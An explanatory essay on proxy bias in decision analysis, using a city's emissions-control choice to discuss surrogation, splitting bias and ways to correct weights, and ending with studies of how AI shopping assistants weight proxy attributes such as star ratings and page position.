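People can also act as if a measure were the objective it stands for. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, call this surrogation. A company that wants loyal customers may track a satisfaction score, and its managers may come to treat a higher score as if it were loyalty. UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* compares this to judging your health by your step count alone and ignoring diet, posture and mental health.

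Of these effects, surrogation is the closest to proxy bias. An official who treats emissions as if they were illness will give them illness's full weight of 0.6 instead of 0.375, and relying on relative importance leads to the same weight. The explanations are also similar. Choi and colleagues start from attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one. An official who relies on relative importance does this by answering "does health matter more than money?" instead of "what is it worth to remove 100 tons?"

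An official who surrogates has stopped thinking about illness, whereas one who relies on relative importance may know that emissions aren't illness and still not use that knowledge when setting the weight.

Choi and colleagues predicted that surrogation would be strongest when managers' pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal, and weaker when it depended on several. Two experiments supported both predictions. In a real company, pay also makes surrogation hard to recognize, because a manager whose bonus depends on a satisfaction score has good reason to pursue it even without confusing the score with satisfaction itself.

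Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, found that people surrogated less if they had chosen the strategy themselves. Deliberating about the strategy did not reduce surrogation similarly, which surprised the researchers. On this evidence, the city's officials, who wrote their own list of objectives, should be less prone to surrogation than officials who inherit a table of measures in tons and dollars. A public consultation that lets residents discuss the objectives but not choose them might do little to prevent surrogation.

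Black, Kirwan and colleagues (2024), in *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, recorded people's brain activity as they processed phrases about measures and strategic objectives. Phrases about measures produced more activity than phrases about objectives in brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones, and less activity in regions that respond more to abstract words. People therefore seem to process measures as concrete and objectives as abstract, which may be why they give measures too much weight.

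More brain activity and longer response times were also associated with less surrogation. Black and colleagues conclude that thinking harder can reduce it. They may be right, but the slower responses could instead be a result of not surrogating, since people who keep both the measure and the objective in mind have more to think about. The 2013 finding on deliberation is another reason to be cautious about their conclusion.

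If concreteness causes surrogation, the effect should be weaker in the city than in a company that wants to be innovative, because a person ill in bed is at least as easy to picture as a ton of soot.

### Working for points

A manager may not know exactly how a satisfaction score relates to loyalty, so it is hard to say how much of the extra weight is a mistake. Hsee et al. (2003) avoided this difficulty with an ice cream experiment in *Medium Maximization*. They studied what they call a medium, a token such as points or money that people earn through effort. It has no value in itself, but people can trade it for something they want.

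According to AcaWiki's *Medium maximization*, one group of students chose between working six minutes for a gallon of vanilla ice cream and working seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. About three-quarters chose the shorter task. A second group had the same choice, but the shorter task earned 60 points and the longer one earned 100. Any total from 50 to 99 points could be exchanged for the vanilla, and 100 points for the pistachio. More than half of this group chose the longer task.

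The extra 40 points could be exchanged only for a flavor that most of the first group had turned down. The points may have made pistachio look like the premium flavor, although the first group also had to work longer for it and mostly didn't want it.

Hsee et al. call this an illusion of advantage, because the points make an option look better than it is. They also found that a medium can make an uncertain outcome look certain, or make shrinking returns look constant. Emissions could have the same effects. Engineers can promise that a filter will remove 80 tons, even though nobody can guarantee how many people will stay well as a result. The last ton removed also looks like the first, even if the air was already clean enough, so an official could wrongly treat the value of removing emissions as linear.

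The 1987 study leaves open whether people would overweight a proxy even if they knew exactly how it related to the objective. In the ice cream experiment, the students knew what every total would buy, and the points still swayed them. But they were choosing between tasks, not setting weights, and they earned the points themselves, whereas a city doesn't collect tons. Medium maximization makes it more believable that proxy bias would persist even if the proxy were fully explained, but it can't account for the pattern of weights that pointed to relative importance.

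### Splitting an objective

Splitting bias is the tendency to give an objective more total weight when the analyst divides it into more attributes, so unlike the effects so far, it cannot occur with a single measure. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight three objectives divided into a total of three, four, five or six attributes. The more finely divided objectives got significantly more weight, whichever of several methods the researchers used. The bias was somewhat smaller when they inferred the weights from judgments of whole options.

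Weber and colleagues thought that an objective comes to mind more easily when it is spelled out. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (Jacobi and Hobbs, 2007) suggests instead that people start by giving every attribute the same weight and then adjust too little.

For example, with the city's figures, the correct weights are 0.625 for cost and 0.375 for emissions, which values the full swing in emissions at $60 million. If emissions are the only proxy, an official who starts from equal weights and adjusts only halfway to the correct ones gives emissions a weight of 0.44 and values the swing at $78 million. If the analyst adds the pollutant's concentration downtown as a second proxy, the official starts with a third of the weight on each attribute and ends with 0.52 on the two proxies together. Cleaning the air then seems worth $109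 million, although it prevents no more illness than before.

Relative importance can inflate the weight a second time. If an official also thought that air pollution deserved the 0.6 that belongs to illness, they would adjust toward the wrong target, and the two proxies would end up with 0.63. At that weight, the same clean air would be valued at $173 million.

The two biases may also share a cause. Each part of a divided objective covers a smaller swing in value than the whole. People adjust their weights too little for the size of a swing, as von Nitzsch and Weber found for ranges, so they would give each part too much weight.

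In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) object that researchers had drawn conclusions about individuals from the average weights of large groups. Averages tend toward equal weights even when few individuals weight the attributes equally, so they are a poor guide to what any one person did. In *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008) largely answer this objection by studying a real decision about regulating a lake and river system. They instructed and trained people to avoid the bias, and most of the university students avoided it, but nearly all the local residents still gave an objective more weight when it had more attributes. The residents' result is more worrying because analysts consult residents in such decisions.

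Most of the evidence for splitting bias comes from procedures in which people weight all the attributes together, but this seems to be rare in practice. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, collected 61 environmental and energy decisions, and only one of the studies mentions weighting the attributes this way. In most of them, people had weighted the main objectives first and then divided each objective's weight among its attributes.

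Marttunen and colleagues compared the objective with the most attributes to the one with the fewest in 103 sets of weights. In 71 percent of the sets, the attributes under the objective with the fewest had a higher average weight. In about a third, the two objectives had nearly the same total weight, regardless of how many attributes each had. The researchers call this asymmetry bias and describe it as the opposite of splitting bias.

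Whether it is a bias depends on what the attributes are. Marttunen and colleagues imagine seven equally important attributes, two under one objective and five under another. The second objective should then get two and a half times the weight of the first, and people who weight both objectives equally give the five attributes too little weight. But if the five are proxies for a single objective, they should share one weight among them. We can't tell from real cases which weights were correct, and the same person doesn't weight both a short list and a long one. So the meta-analysis doesn't refute the splitting experiments. It does suggest that extra proxies do less harm when people weight the objective before they see its parts, though Marttunen and colleagues note that splitting bias can occur with that procedure too.

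The real cases also provide little evidence that people stay close to equal weights. In the sets used to test this, the lowest weight on a main objective averaged 0.15 and the highest averaged 0.43. People could still have started from equal weights, but if so, they moved far from them.

Environmental objectives had an average weight of 0.38 in these cases, compared with 0.22 for economic ones. Marttunen and colleagues mention overweighted proxies as one possible reason for the gap, citing the 1987 experiment. But it is weak evidence of proxy bias outside the laboratory, because many participants were especially concerned about the environment and few would have had to pay for the projects.

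Surrogation was weaker when pay depended on several measures, but splitting bias makes it less clear that adding measures helps. With a second proxy, the city's officials may remember that neither one is the objective, but they may also put more total weight on air pollution.

### One proxy described in words

Suppose the city's table gives each control's cost in dollars but describes its emissions only as low, moderate or high. A key shows how many tons each word stands for, so the officials lose no information. None of these experiments tested a proxy in this way, but their explanations suggest different answers about how much weight emissions would get.

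| Effect | Expected weight for emissions |
|---|---|
| Relative importance | Too high, because the words still bring health to mind |
| Quantification fixation | Lower than if the table showed tons, because cost is now the only number |
| Preference for objective measures | No change if the words come from the specifications, but lower if they are somebody's opinion |
| Surrogation | Too high if officials treat "low emissions" as meaning "healthy town" |
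| Medium maximization | Possibly too high, because a better label still looks like a gain |
| Splitting bias | No extra weight, because there is only one proxy |

If the officials still paid far more than $150,000 for each case prevented, the most likely causes would be relative importance and surrogation. An analyst could try to tell these apart by asking the officials, just before they set the weight, how many cases they would expect at each level of emissions. The question should help an official whose surrogation had led them to stop thinking about illness, but one relying on relative importance could answer it correctly and still give emissions a weight of 0.6.

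## Correcting the weight of a proxy

An official can know roughly how many people a ton of pollution makes ill and still ignore that number when setting a weight. Remedies for proxy bias therefore either remove the proxy from the question or make the official use the number. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend avoiding proxies or, if that isn't possible, modeling how the proxy affects the fundamental objective and asking for weights on the objective. An analyst who can do neither can still state the proxy's expected effect in the question and check the answer by converting it to money.

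No one has published a replication of the 1987 experiment, so the evidence for these remedies comes from simulations and experiments on related mistakes. Some of the remedies are only recommendations from experienced analysts.

### Replacing the proxy

The analyst should first try to measure the objective itself. The company choosing a factory site in Brazil scored each site by how many months the authority would take to process a planning application. It could instead have asked a local lawyer how likely each authority was to refuse. The city measured its objective directly when it rated disruption on a constructed scale instead of counting working days. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt say that using a natural or constructed attribute for the fundamental objective avoids proxy bias, which is true by definition because the attribute is no longer a proxy.

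The weight can still be wrong. Suppose the city has a forecast of illness cases for every control, and the forecasts range from 300 to 700. Officials who rely on relative importance will still give illness a weight of 0.6 and overpay, just as they would have with tons, so the analyst still has to point out that the range is narrow. But the officials can now consider what it is worth to spare 400 people an illness without having to guess at medical facts.

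### Forecasts from experts, weights from officials

If the effect of each control is measured only in tons of emissions, experts can supply the model that links emissions to illness, while the officials weight illness and cost. The analyst then calculates the weight of emissions from the doctor's estimates and the officials' price per case, so nobody has to judge how important a ton is.

The model can be as short as the doctor's two-row table, but the way the analyst asks for the estimates matters, because experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cite two studies that found less overconfidence when the analyst named a value and asked for its probability ("How likely is it that more than 700 people will fall ill?") than when the analyst named a probability and asked for the value.

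They also describe a procedure for groups of experts, developed for a study of nuclear power plant risks. The experts met to exchange views, worked separately, and met again to discuss their methods but not their probabilities. Analysts then questioned each expert individually, showed the group the results, let the experts revise their answers after discussing disagreements, and averaged the final answers without requiring agreement. A city could run a smaller version with three doctors in an afternoon.

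The same division of labor helps when somebody hands the decision maker a ready-made list of attributes, as a contractor's brochure does. Butler, Dyer and Jia (2006) studied this situation in *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models*, in which the decision maker predicts each objective from the attributes and weights only the objectives. In the simplest case, where every relation is a straight line and values add, the value of moving attribute i across its whole range is

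sᵢ = Σⱼ tⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here dᵢⱼ is the improvement in objective j that the move should bring, and tⱼ is what one unit of that improvement is worth. Dividing each sᵢ by the sum of all the sᵢ gives the weights.

Suppose the contractor's table lists price, tons emitted and the truckloads of waste that each control produces. The full swing in price is worth $100 million. The full swing in tons prevents 400 cases and 50 hazy days, worth a total of $70 million at the officials' prices. Going from the most truckloads to the fewest saves $24 million in haulage and prevents 40 cases, worth $6 million, by keeping exhaust fumes off residential streets. An official who weighted truckloads directly might have thought only of the traffic and missed both effects. The three swings are worth $200 million in total, so the weights are 0.5 for price, 0.35 for tons and 0.15 for truckloads.

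In simulations by Butler, Dyer and Jia, this approach did better than direct weighting for all but short lists, probably because direct weighting makes people do the whole sum in their heads for every attribute. With a short list the sum is easy, and the extra questions introduce errors. The simulations therefore support breaking up a long judgment, but they can't show how much of a real official's proxy bias would disappear, because simulated decision makers make only the errors that researchers program into them.

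Asking more officials wouldn't remove proxy bias either. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error*, another simulation study, compared weighting techniques on the assumption that people's judgments are right on average, with only random errors. Proxy bias doesn't fit that assumption, because almost everyone in the experiment by Fischer and colleagues erred in the same direction. Averaging ten officials' weights for emissions would therefore give a more stable weight, but it would still be too high.

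### Stating the effect in the question

Sometimes the officials have to assign a weight to tons of emissions, perhaps because a regulation uses tons or because the doctor will give only one rough figure. The analyst can then state the health effect in the swing question: "Emissions fall from 100 tons to 0, which we expect to prevent 400 cases of illness. If saving $100 million gets 100 points, how many does this get?" At the officials' own price per case, the answer should be 60.

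Some evidence suggests that stating the effect changes what people do. *Translated Attributes as Choice Architecture* (Ungemach, Camilleri and colleagues, 2017) analyzed the choices of 761 Americans between a cheaper car and a more fuel-efficient one that would cost $1,425 more over five years, including fuel. Everyone saw the price and the annual fuel cost. Half also saw gallons used per 100 miles, and the other half saw a greenhouse gas rating from 1 to 10. More people chose the efficient car when they saw the rating, and the difference was larger among people with stronger environmental values. People's choices didn't correlate with how closely they thought fuel cost and emissions were related. An analyst therefore shouldn't assume that officials who know pollution makes people ill will think of the illness without being reminded.

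This does not test the remedy, because the experiment measured choices but had no correct weight to compare them with. A greenhouse gas rating is also a proxy for harm to the climate, so some of the buyers it influenced may have given it too much weight.

The remedy could backfire. In another of the experiments, people chose the efficient car more often when they saw fuel economy in two forms instead of one, whichever forms those were. If the city's table has separate columns for tons and for the cases those tons cause, clean air may get extra weight just because it appears twice. The analyst should put tons and cases in the same column and score only one of them.

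The analyst should then convert the answer into money. Suppose the officials give emissions 100 points, the same as cost. The swing is then worth $100 million, or $250,000 per case. The analyst asks whether they would pay that much. They may lower the weight, explain that they were also thinking of haze, or decide that $150,000 was too little. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report that most analysts use swing weights and cross-check them with a few tradeoffs. In the range experiments, people adjusted their weights much better with these methods than when they rated importance, but still not fully.

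Using money as the measure introduces its own bias, because people give extra weight to whichever attribute they measure with. Lahtinen, Hämäläinen and Jenytin assumed an extra weight of 10 to 50 percent in their simulations for *A Systemic Perspective on Bias Mitigation in Decision Analysis*. An official with this bias would price the $60 million swing at between $40 million and $55 million. This error is much smaller than the $150 million that relative importance produces, so the check is still worth making.

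One solution is to measure trade-offs in an attribute on which the options are equal. If every control takes the same time to install, the officials could say how many extra months of construction they would accept to get clean air, and how many to save $100 million. Lahtinen and colleagues tested this idea on simulated decision makers who used even swaps, a method that makes the options equal on one attribute at a time by adjusting another to compensate. With the standard version, they made the same choice as an unbiased person 86 percent of the time. Measuring trade-offs in a neutral attribute and comparing the options with an imaginary middling one raised this to 94 percent. The most elaborate version reached 98 percent but needed about twice as many swaps.

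### Anchoring in tradeoff questions

Tradeoff questions are also open to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting number. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) had 336 people compare apartments by rent, commute and distance to the shops. A typical question described one apartment with the shortest commute and the highest rent, €1,500, and another with the longest commute. Participants lowered the second apartment's rent from €1,500 until the two seemed equally good. Someone who stops too soon understates the importance of the commute and overstates that of rent.

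The researchers compared questions in which people adjusted their most important attribute with questions in which they adjusted the others to match a full swing in their least important one.

| Average weight | Adjusting the most important attribute | Matching the least important attribute | Both sets of questions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important attribute | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Middle attribute | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
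| Least important attribute | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

These gaps changed rankings, even though they look small. When Sun and colleagues used each person's two sets of weights to rank simulated apartments, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.69, where 1 means identical. This means about 15 percent of apartment pairs switched order.

The last column comes from the best-worst tradeoff method, which finds the single set of weights that best fits both kinds of answer. Sun and colleagues conclude that it reduces anchoring, but the case is weaker than it sounds, because a compromise between two sets of answers will usually fall between them, and nobody knows the participants' true weights. The method is still a sensible precaution, since the two kinds of question should in theory push the weights in opposite directions. It takes 17 questions for ten attributes, compared with 9 for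 the ordinary procedure.

The city has only cost and emissions, so its analyst has one comparison to make and nothing to combine. The analyst can have the officials make it twice, from a high starting cost and a low one. Paying $100 million for no emissions should seem as good to them as paying $40 million for 100 tons. If they start at $100 million for the 100 tons and work down, they might stop at $50 million, which values the swing at $50 million. If they start at nothing and work up, they might stop at $30 million, which values it at $70 million. The $20 million gap shows how much the starting point matters, and the midpoint of $60 million is a better guess than either answer.

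An analyst who always starts at the highest cost will tend to get too low a weight for emissions. That could, by luck, offset some of the officials' proxy bias, but nobody would know how much remained.

### The break-even test

All these methods still rely on a forecast that could be wrong. To see whether an error would matter, the analyst can work backward from a program's price. If a program costs C million dollars and removes a fraction f of the emissions, and each ton causes the same number of cases, it pays for itself only if the full swing prevents at least

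N = C / (0.15 × f)

cases, where 0.15 is the price of a case in millions of dollars. For the $90 million program, N is 90 / (0.15 × 0.8), the 750 found earlier. The table adds the $25 million program considered earlier and a third one that the city should accept.

| Program | Cases the full swing must prevent | Decision with the estimate of 400 | Error that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 million for 80 tons | 750 | Refuse | True figure at least 88% higher |
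| $25 million for 40 tons | 417 | Refuse | True figure at least 4% higher |
| $40 million for 80 tons | 333 | Accept | True figure more than 17% lower |

The officials could also raise the price of a case by a third, to $200,000, but that would lower the threshold for the $90 million program only to about 563 cases, still 41 percent above the estimate. The $25 million program is too close to call, especially since the relation between tons and cases may be curved.

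The advantage of this test over the other remedies is that nobody has to weight emissions. The officials only need a price per case and a view on whether 750 is believable. The arithmetic needs no experiment to support it, but it may not persuade an official who feels strongly about clean air. Lahtinen and colleagues found very little work on reducing biases in practice.

### Objections to impact models

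People often complain that impact models take time and money. An analyst can estimate when one isn't worth buying. Suppose either all the doctor's low figures are correct, or all the middle ones, or all the high ones. The full swing then prevents 300, 400 or 500 cases, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The city should pay nothing for even a perfect study of the $90 million program, because 500 cases is well short of the 750 needed to justify it. For the $25 million program, a perfect study has a one-in-four chance of showing that the figure is 500. The program would then be worth $30 million, a gain of $5 million, so the study is worth up to $1.25 million on average.

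Impact models also give experts some of the power that belongs to elected officials. A doctor who badly wants cleaner air could inflate the forecast. Based on the break-even figures, the doctor would have to inflate it by 88 percent to get the $90 million program through, but by only 4 percent for the $25 million one. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt consider all biases that come from wanting a particular result hard to correct, and suggest using several experts with different points of view. The officials still control the price per case, and if they weighted tons directly, they would have to make the medical judgment themselves.

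The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raised a third objection, against its own work, in a January 2026 rule on combustion turbines. It wrote that its past practices had often given the public "a false sense of precision" about the dollar value of reducing fine particles and ozone. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026) explains that the EPA will therefore stop calculating that value. The old calculations covered premature deaths and illnesses such as asthma attacks, according to Jacobo (2026), in *What to know about the new EPA rule on air pollution*. An analysis for the 2024 version of the turbine rule put the long-term health benefits at up to $670 million, but E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* reports that the agency prepared no such forecast for the final rule.

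The agency is right that a single dollar figure can hide a lot of uncertainty. But even without the figure, any decision about how strict to be implies some value for health. Readers then have to supply their own value, and the experiments on quantification fixation suggest that they will give more weight to whatever still has a number, which in many rules is the cost to industry.

A range deals with the problem better. The doctor's figures of 300 to 500 cases mean that the $90 million program would bring health benefits worth between $36 million and $60 million. That range is wide, but even its upper end is well below the program's cost, so the officials can refuse the program. For the $25 million program the range is $18 million to $30 million, and the analyst should tell the officials plainly that the forecast can't show whether the benefits would exceed the cost.

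### When to keep the proxy

Decision makers can reasonably keep a proxy when a better measure couldn't change the choice or would cost more than it could save. If the city has a fixed budget and every control would go on the same smokestack, the officials can buy the control with the lowest emissions that fits the budget, without setting a weight. A town choosing between two filters whose prices differ by $200,000 has no reason to commission a million-dollar health study.

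Keeping the proxy is much harder to defend when the options affect the objective in different ways, such as when only one of two filters catches the finest particles. No single weight for tons is then right for both filters, so the analyst needs at least a rough forecast for each. When one weight is enough, the analyst should write the assumed number of cases per ton next to it, so that a doctor who knows better can correct that number.

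## When an AI assistant chooses the attributes for a recommendation

When someone asks an AI assistant for "a quiet flat", the assistant chooses the attributes, and the user may see only the flats it recommends. No analyst writes down what each number stands for or how large an effect it assumes. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes assistants that draw up a shortlist, such as ChatGPT's shopping research, from agents that pick one product for the user to approve. Meta's Muse can then buy it. Both kinds must turn a short request into attributes and weights, and a proxy can enter at every step.

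### From a request to a ranking

The assistant first infers what the user wants. "Quiet" might mean sleeping with the window open, taking work calls undisturbed or not hearing the neighbors. "A good school" might mean one where the user's child will learn a lot or make friends. An assistant that doesn't ask has to assume the user means what people usually mean, which makes the typical user a proxy for the actual one.

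The assistant then looks for attributes its tools can measure. A listings site gives the rent, floor area and address, but rarely the noise in the bedroom at night. The assistant can use the address to calculate the distance to the nearest main road instead. For schools, it can look up average exam results, which depend on which children a school admits as well as how well it teaches them.

The assistant may use some of these attributes as filters. If it drops every flat within 200 meters of a main road, the user will never see a quiet flat 150 meters from one, however low the rent. A filter can therefore give a proxy more influence than any weight would.

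The assistant may weigh the remaining attributes by the user's words alone. The user stressed quiet, so the assistant gives distance, its proxy for quiet, all the weight that quiet deserves. We would call this the relative importance heuristic in a person.

Finally, the assistant ranks the flats and describes them. If it calls the first one "the quietest" when it knows only that the flat is the farthest from a main road, the user can't tell that it used a proxy.

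People can choose badly from a shortlist even when the ranking is right. In a mathematical model by Guo and colleagues, an assistant recommends the two best products for each consumer, who then gives too much weight to whichever attribute stands out, price or quality. Some consumers switch to a cheaper product and lose more in quality than they save, even though the product they would otherwise have bought is still on the list and now has a lower price. An agent that chooses for them avoids that mistake. But the model assumes that the assistant knows exactly what each consumer values, and an assistant usually doesn't know that from a request as short as "a quiet flat".

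### What the request leaves out

People asked to state their objectives leave out many of them. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) had MBA students list everything that mattered to them in a decision, then showed them a master list of about 30 objectives and asked which of those mattered. The table shows how many of the objectives they chose students had already named, on average, and how many they recognized only on seeing the list.

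| Decision | Students | Already named | Recognized only on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a business school | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing a business school (second group) | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The first two groups had already made their decision, so they had presumably thought about it before. The third group was still choosing an internship and had a week to think about its objectives, with a reminder halfway through. All three groups still missed about half of their objectives.

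The internship students rated the objectives they had missed nearly as important as the ones they had named, with averages of 6.8 and 7.4 out of 9. In the second group, 35 percent of the students had failed to name the objective they ranked first a week later.

People shown a list may tick anything that sounds sensible, although the internship students gave only 2.9 out of 9 to an irrelevant objective that the researchers had slipped in. A bigger problem is that Bond and colleagues didn't separate fundamental objectives from means objectives. Their internship list includes improving one's resume, becoming more attractive to employers and working at a respected company, which for many students must be nearly the same objective. The students may therefore have missed fewer separate concerns than the totals suggest. Still, somebody who asks for a quiet flat probably also cares about daylight,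 damp and the journey to work, and the assistant has to ask about these or guess.

Assistants don't seem to ask enough. *AcCoRD* (2026) tested five models on shopping and travel tasks with simulated users, who kept some preferences to themselves and formed others only when the assistant showed them something relevant. For example, a shopper might learn from the assistant that running shoes can have carbon-fiber plates, and then want them. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied all of a user's preferences less than 30 percent of the time. Prompting the models to reason about what they didn't know about the user made little difference. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate mobile phones, the best agent obtained just 44.3 percent of the information available only by asking.

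### Knowing someone's weights and applying them

Even if the assistant asked and the user explained exactly how much each attribute was worth, the assistant could still get the ranking wrong. In *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task*, Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002) had 80 MBA students imagine working for a company that sells ski vacations. Bar graphs showed how much the company valued each level of price, slope quality, snow, travel time and nightlife. The students practiced on simple trade-offs, with feedback, and could earn around $5 extra for judging accurately.

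The students made systematic mistakes even with the company's values in front of them, and so did those in a second study with more complicated values. When they rated trips or chose among three, they gave too much weight to the difference between a bad and a middling level of an attribute. This bias was strongest when they chose, possibly because they ruled out any trip with the lowest level on some attribute. When they named the price that would make two trips equally good, they gave too much weight to price.

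The researchers left numbers off the bars so that students couldn't calculate the answers. An AI assistant that has the weights and scores can compute the weighted sum in a few lines of code and avoid these particular errors, which is a good reason to prefer a calculation to an overall impression. But the sum will still be wrong if the assistant has multiplied distance from a main road by the weight the user gave to quiet.

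### What language models respond to when they shop

Most experiments on how language models weigh attributes involve shopping. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models choose between pairs of products on a mock shopping site, in more than 80,000 trials. For 14 of the models, the higher star rating made a product roughly 30 to 80 percentage points more likely to be chosen. Among 30 people who chose between the same products, the difference was 5 points, which could easily be due to chance. Star ratings are a proxy for quality, and earlier research that Cherep and colleagues cite found that they often correlate poorly with objective measures of quality.

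That comparison may make the models look worse than they are. Someone who gives ratings a tiny weight will still pick the higher-rated of two otherwise equal products every time, so a high choice rate can reflect consistency instead of a large weight. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, avoided this problem by measuring the weight in money. They showed models two matched products, added a sentence to the description of one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. For six of the added sentences, GPT-4o chose the product with the sentence in at least 95 percent of trials when prices were equal, but the price increases needed to offset those sentences ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent.

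Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, also converted their results into prices. They randomly varied the positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges of eight products in a mock store. The table shows how much a seller could raise the price after each improvement without making the model less likely to choose the product.

| Improvement | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
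|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | About 100% | About 100% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| 0.1 more stars | About 33% | 67% | About 25% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

With GPT-4.1, an extra tenth of a star in a lamp's rating would offset a price increase from $30 to $50. I doubt many shoppers would accept that trade. The model was also inconsistent. When products differed only by a tenth of a star, it failed to pick the better-rated one about 15 percent of the time.

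Giving weight to an attribute is most clearly a mistake when the attribute carries no information. Allouah and colleagues assigned products' positions at random, so a place in the top row was no evidence of quality. It might be in a real store, and the models may have learned to use position as a proxy, but telling them to ignore it had little effect. Buecheler and colleagues found that GPT-4o would accept a 22.3 percent higher price for headphones that "9 out of 10 buyers" keep than for headphones that 1 out of 10 buyers returns, although the two descriptions are equivalent.

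It is harder to judge whether the models gave ratings and badges too much weight, because these may well be informative. Allouah and colleagues also told the models to choose what would suit a typical person rather than a particular user, so there were no true weights to compare the models' weights with.

In one experiment with six models, Cherep and colleagues described the user in sentences such as "The user is on a tight budget." The models then chose mainly by the stated preference and largely stopped responding to the other attributes. This is the most worrying finding for the flat hunter because, if assistants treat flats the same way, a user who stresses quiet could end up with the flat farthest from the road at almost any rent.

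These are not the newest models, and results can change quickly. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the bottom row of the page, but the official release favored the top row. Models also differ a great deal at any one time. A recommendation from "audio experts" was worth 19.8 percent of the price of headphones to GPT-4o but only 1.6 percent to Claude Sonnet.

### No direct test of proxy bias

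Nobody appears to have published a direct test of proxy bias in a language model. Such a test would repeat the 1987 experiment's comparison of weights, using a model instead of people.

There seems to be no direct test of quantification fixation either. Buecheler and colleagues came closest when they rewrote percentages as fractions and put ratings on a different scale. Neither change noticeably affected GPT-4o's choices. But the original and rewritten versions both used numbers, and Chang and colleagues found the effect in people when one attribute had a number and the other didn't.

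We can't assume that models share people's biases. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choices between a standard product and a premium one. They varied the context with cues that make people care more about quality or more about price, such as whether the purchase is a treat or a routine replacement. The average model chose the premium product more than twice as often with a quality cue as with a price cue, much as people would. But among the ten models whose sensitivities the researchers could measure, the model became both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as expected, in only 26 percent of the combinations of model and cue. So a model can make the same choice as a person without reweighting the attributes in the same way, and proxy bias in people is only a reason to test for it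 in models.

### An audit of three flats

Suppose a user is choosing among flats that rent for $1,000 to $2,000 a month, with bedroom noise at night ranging from 25 to 55 decibels. The user tells an assistant that quiet and rent matter equally. The user also confirms that going from the noisiest flat to the quietest would be worth an extra $1,000 a month, so weights of 0.5 each are right. If every decibel matters equally, each is worth about $33 a month.

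The assistant has no noise readings, so it uses each flat's distance from a main road, which ranges from 50 to 400 meters. Traffic noise falls by roughly 3 decibels each time the distance doubles. The distance doubles three times between 50 and 400 meters, so the farthest flat should be about 9 decibels quieter than the nearest. The rest of the 30-decibel range comes from things like the neighbors, the glazing and which way the bedroom faces.

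By the rule for weighting a proxy,

weight of distance / weight of rent = (0.5 / 0.5) × (9 / 30) = 0.3

which gives distance a weight of 0.3 / 1.3 = 0.23 and rent a weight of 0.77. The last three columns of the table score three flats with the assistant's original weights, with the corrected ones, and with actual noise readings in place of distance. Each doubling of distance earns a third of the distance score.

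| Flat | Rent | Distance | Measured noise | Distance weighted 0.5 | Distance weighted 0.23 | Measured noise weighted 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,750 | 400 m | 36 dB | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| B | $1,300 | 100 m | 42 dB | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| C | $1,600 | 50 m | 27 dB | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

With equal weights, the assistant recommends flat A, which costs $450 a month more than B. Judging by distance, A should be 6 decibels quieter, which is worth only $200 to this user. The mistake is the weight of 0.5 on distance, which treats 9 decibels as worth $1,000, or $111 per decibel, more than three times what the user would pay.

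Correcting the weight on distance stops the user from overpaying for it and moves B to the top, which is the best the assistant can do with distance alone. But the user would be happiest in C, which is right by the main road and has triple glazing and a bedroom at the back. C costs $300 more than B but is 15 decibels quieter, which is worth $500 to the user. No weight on distance could have put C first, because B is both cheaper and farther from the road. The assistant would need a noise reading to know that C is quiet.

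### Checking an assistant's ranking

The user can start by asking the assistant what each criterion stands for. For "distance from a main road," the assistant should answer something like "traffic noise at night," and the user can then point out that the real problem is the neighbors. The user can also ask for a long list of things people care about in a flat and tick the ones that apply. Bond and colleagues noted that such lists take time to make and are rarely available, but an assistant can write one in seconds.

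Next, the user should ask how many decibels quieter the assistant assumes a flat would be at 400 meters than at 100. Even a rough answer, such as "about 6 decibels", lets the user decide whether the difference is worth $450 a month. "Significantly quieter" is too vague for anyone to set a weight with.

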